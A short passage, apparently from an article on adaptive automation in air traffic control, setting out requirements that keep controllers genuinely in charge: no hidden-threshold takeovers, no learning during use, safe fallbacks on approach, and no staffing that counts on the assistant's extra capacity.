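Some conflicts have no acceptable compromise. An assistant shouldn't take over or return tasks solely because a hidden estimate of the operator's state has crossed a threshold. Even if the estimate is often right, the operator can't know when control will shift. The assistant could still use the estimate to decide when to remove clutter from the screen, where a mistake does less harm.

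The requirements also exclude an assistant that keeps learning during use, because controllers would be relying on their experience of a system that has since changed. An assistant without a safe fallback should not keep handling an aircraft during the last few miles of an approach, because the slowest controllers might not have time to take over.

The hardest restriction for managers is that they can't count on the assistant's extra capacity when they set staffing. Suppose a controller can safely handle 12 aircraft an hour alone, and the assistant can take another four. If managers schedule 16, the controller still has the right to refuse the assistant's offers or take back all its aircraft, but doing either would overload the controller. Human control would then be nominal, however good the screen and the veto period were.

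This restriction weakens one of the main commercial reasons for adaptive automation. In CODA's trial, Bonelli found no measurable effect on cost efficiency or on the number of aircraft handled, but he expects the system to allow more traffic eventually. Managers could add four aircraft to the 12 only if those four could wait safely whenever the controller declined help or the assistant failed. Departures can wait on the ground, but arrivals need enough fuel and room in a holding pattern, and someone has to put them there before the controller is overloaded.
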